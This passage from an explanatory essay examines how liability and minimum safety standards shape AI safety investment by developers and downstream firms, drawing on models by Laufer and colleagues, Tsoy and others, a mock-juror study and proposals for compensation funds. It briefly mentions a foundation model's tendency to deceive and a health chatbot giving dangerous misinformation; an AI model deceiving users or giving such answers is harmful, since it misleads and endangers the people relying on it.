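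The firms might also solve the problem by contract. If they share the loss equally, each could promise to spend £6 million on its precaution and to pay the other £2 million if it does not. Skipping the precaution gains a firm only £1 million, so this penalty is enough to deter it. If the integrator bore the whole loss, it could offer the developer anything between £6 million and £10 million to take its precaution, and both would gain. More generally, the Coase theorem holds that if bargaining is free and nothing prevents a deal, the parties will reach the cheapest arrangement whoever is liable.

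Bargaining is rarely that easy in a supply chain. The integrator would have to verify that the developer had retrained its model, and the developer would have to be able to pay the penalty. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström 1998) studies agents who work on a project one after another, much as firms in a supply chain do. Because each agent could lose only a limited amount, the Coase theorem did not apply, and how the agents divided the gains affected how well the project went. Firms also bargain only over losses they expect to bear, so if the law leaves the whole loss with the baker, neither firm has a reason to pay the other to prevent it.

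### How a weak standard can reduce safety

A regulator can avoid arguments about shares by setting a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what happens if this standard applies to a developer, to a downstream firm that adapts its model, or to both. The downstream firm could be a fine-tuner or an integrator. Events happen in a fixed order:

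1. The regulator announces the minimum standards.
2. The two firms bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to a chosen level of safety, or withdraws.
4. The downstream firm adds more safety, or withdraws.
5. The firms divide the revenue as agreed. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

The full model also lets firms invest in performance. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they choose. Revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples the cost:

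firm's profit = its share of revenue × final safety − (its own contribution)²

With equal shares and no regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, because contributing more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Together they would earn the most if each contributed 0.5, so sharing the revenue halves their effort. This is Holmstrom's problem, except that the firms share a gain instead of a loss.

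The table applies the model's formulas to four possible standards, keeping the revenue shares equal.

| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the final product | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
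| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, regulation backfires. Because the downstream firm must reach 0.49 to sell anything, the developer can contribute nothing and leave all the safety work to that firm. The downstream firm still makes a tiny profit, so it complies rather than withdraws. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without regulation, and the developer earns more.

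A lower standard can do more damage. With equal shares, a minimum just above 0.375 reduces safety by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing as before, so the standard has no effect. A standard of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety as long as the firms stay in the market, because it requires at least the safety they would have reached without it.

Bargaining over revenue does not remove the effect. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the firms choose the split that maximises their total profit. With a minimum of 0.49, they give the developer about 88% of the revenue. Each firm then contributes 0.245, and the downstream firm only breaks even. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, in this version of the model, for every division of revenue that gives both firms something, some weak standard on the downstream firm backfires.

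A strong standard on the downstream firm alone raises safety to 1, but the developer takes all the profit. If the developer must also contribute at least 0.5, safety still reaches 1 and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Both would have liked to promise this effort earlier, and the regulation makes their promises credible, because without it neither could trust the other to spend the money when the time came.

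In the payments case, a regulator might require the bank to keep wrongful transfers below a certain rate. The developer could then cancel its plan to retrain the model if it expected the bank to meet that rate by hiring clerks. Laufer compares this to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

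Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. A standard counts as weak only if it is no higher than the safety the firms would have reached without it. A single minimum for a whole industry could easily be weak for its most careful firms.

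The developer must also already be investing in safety, since otherwise it has no investment to cut. The theoretical model is most convincing for safeguards that either firm can supply, such as filters on prohibited content. It is less convincing for a foundation model's tendency to deceive, because the downstream firm may be unable to correct what the developer leaves undone. In that case, the downstream firm would fail the standard and withdraw, and the developer would lose a customer, which gives the developer a reason to keep investing.

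Laufer and colleagues also assume that the downstream firm can only add safety. The fine-tuning experiments show that it can also remove safety, sometimes by accident. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this in a note in a revised version of their paper and leave it for later work.

A newer model does not produce the backfiring effect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one developer that sells access to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over that firm's fee. Each firm then chooses its own safety investment and output. In this model, a minimum standard never reduces the developer's investment, whether it applies to the downstream firms or to the developer.

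Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the firms agree on a split before anyone invests, so the developer gains nothing extra by saving its customer work. In Tsoy's, the developer negotiates afterwards. If a bank needs a certain level of safety, a safer model saves it money, and the developer can charge for part of that saving.

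Tsoy's developer can charge for only part of the benefit of its investment, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. But competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

Tsoy also considers a law that moves part of the existing liability from the downstream firms to the developer. Safety and profits do not change, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost. If the law moved £5 million of a bank's expected losses to the developer, the bank would pay about £5 million more for access. How liability is divided therefore seems not to matter when the firms bargain over both the fee and the downstream firm's safety work, as they do in this version of the model. A small company that accepts a developer's standard terms does not negotiate either one.

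Neither model establishes how real firms would respond. Together, the two models give regulators a good reason to keep duties on developers when adding duties on deployers, but they are not evidence that existing rules for banks have made AI less safe.

The best amount of liability may also depend on when a developer releases its model. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models AI that could help both attackers and people preparing for attacks. Full liability can be best if the developer keeps attackers out for long enough while others prepare, but a shorter delay with partial liability can be better if delaying wider access is costly.

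### What mock jurors did

No study appears to have measured whether AI firms spend more or less on safety when the law changes who pays. The experiment *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) tests an earlier step, which is how mock jurors divide the fault between a company that deploys generative AI and the person using it.

Some of the blame that belonged to the AI system moved to its user. Under several liability, this leaves the victim with less if the user cannot pay, and it weakens the deployer's incentive to prevent the loss. A company that causes 60% of a loss but expects jurors to assign it 40% will plan its precautions around the lower figure.

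The researchers propose joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users, partly because they expect it to make companies invest more in alignment. The experiment suggests that jurors are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company to make sure the victim gets paid, even if the company is rich. But it studied mock jurors rather than companies, so the effect on spending on alignment is still a prediction.

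### Harms too large to pay for

All four rules assume the firms can pay. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker 2026), the policy writer Dean Ball imagines a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and causes $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, then worth $800 billion, could pay at most 16% of that.

Suppose the attack had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected damage would be $5 billion, but the company could expect to lose no more than $800 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion to remove the danger, even though the expected benefit to society would be well above that. Making several firms each liable for the full loss would not help much if none of them could pay it.

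A regulator can avoid this problem by checking precautions before harm occurs, since even a firm that could never pay $5 trillion can afford an audit. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the event is inadequate for the most advanced models and in some respects perverse, especially because society relies on developers to discover and understand the risks. Fear of lawsuits can discourage that research, just as it discourages firms from sharing information. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks properly.

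### Faults nobody can trace

A court also needs to know which firms contributed to a loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that harms from general-purpose AI can be hard to trace to specific design choices. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. No single setting explains the answer, because its causes include the model's tendency to invent facts, the lack of a decision to refuse such questions, and the choice to use the model for health advice.

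The same paper suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for its share of the clean-up unless it can show otherwise. Putting the burden of proof on the firms would give them a reason to keep good records. A fine-tuner that had tested its model's refusals before and after training could use the results in its defence. The shares would still be hard to set, and if they added up to the whole loss, Holmstrom's problem would return.

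Another model is the American fund for vaccine injuries, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could compensate the baker without deciding which firm was at fault, and the paper proposes it as an addition to fault-based liability.

On its own, such a fund would give each firm little reason to prevent losses. If 1,000 firms paid equal contributions, a firm that prevented £10 million of losses would reduce its own bill by only £10,000. The fund could charge careless firms more, but it would then have to judge how careful each firm had been.
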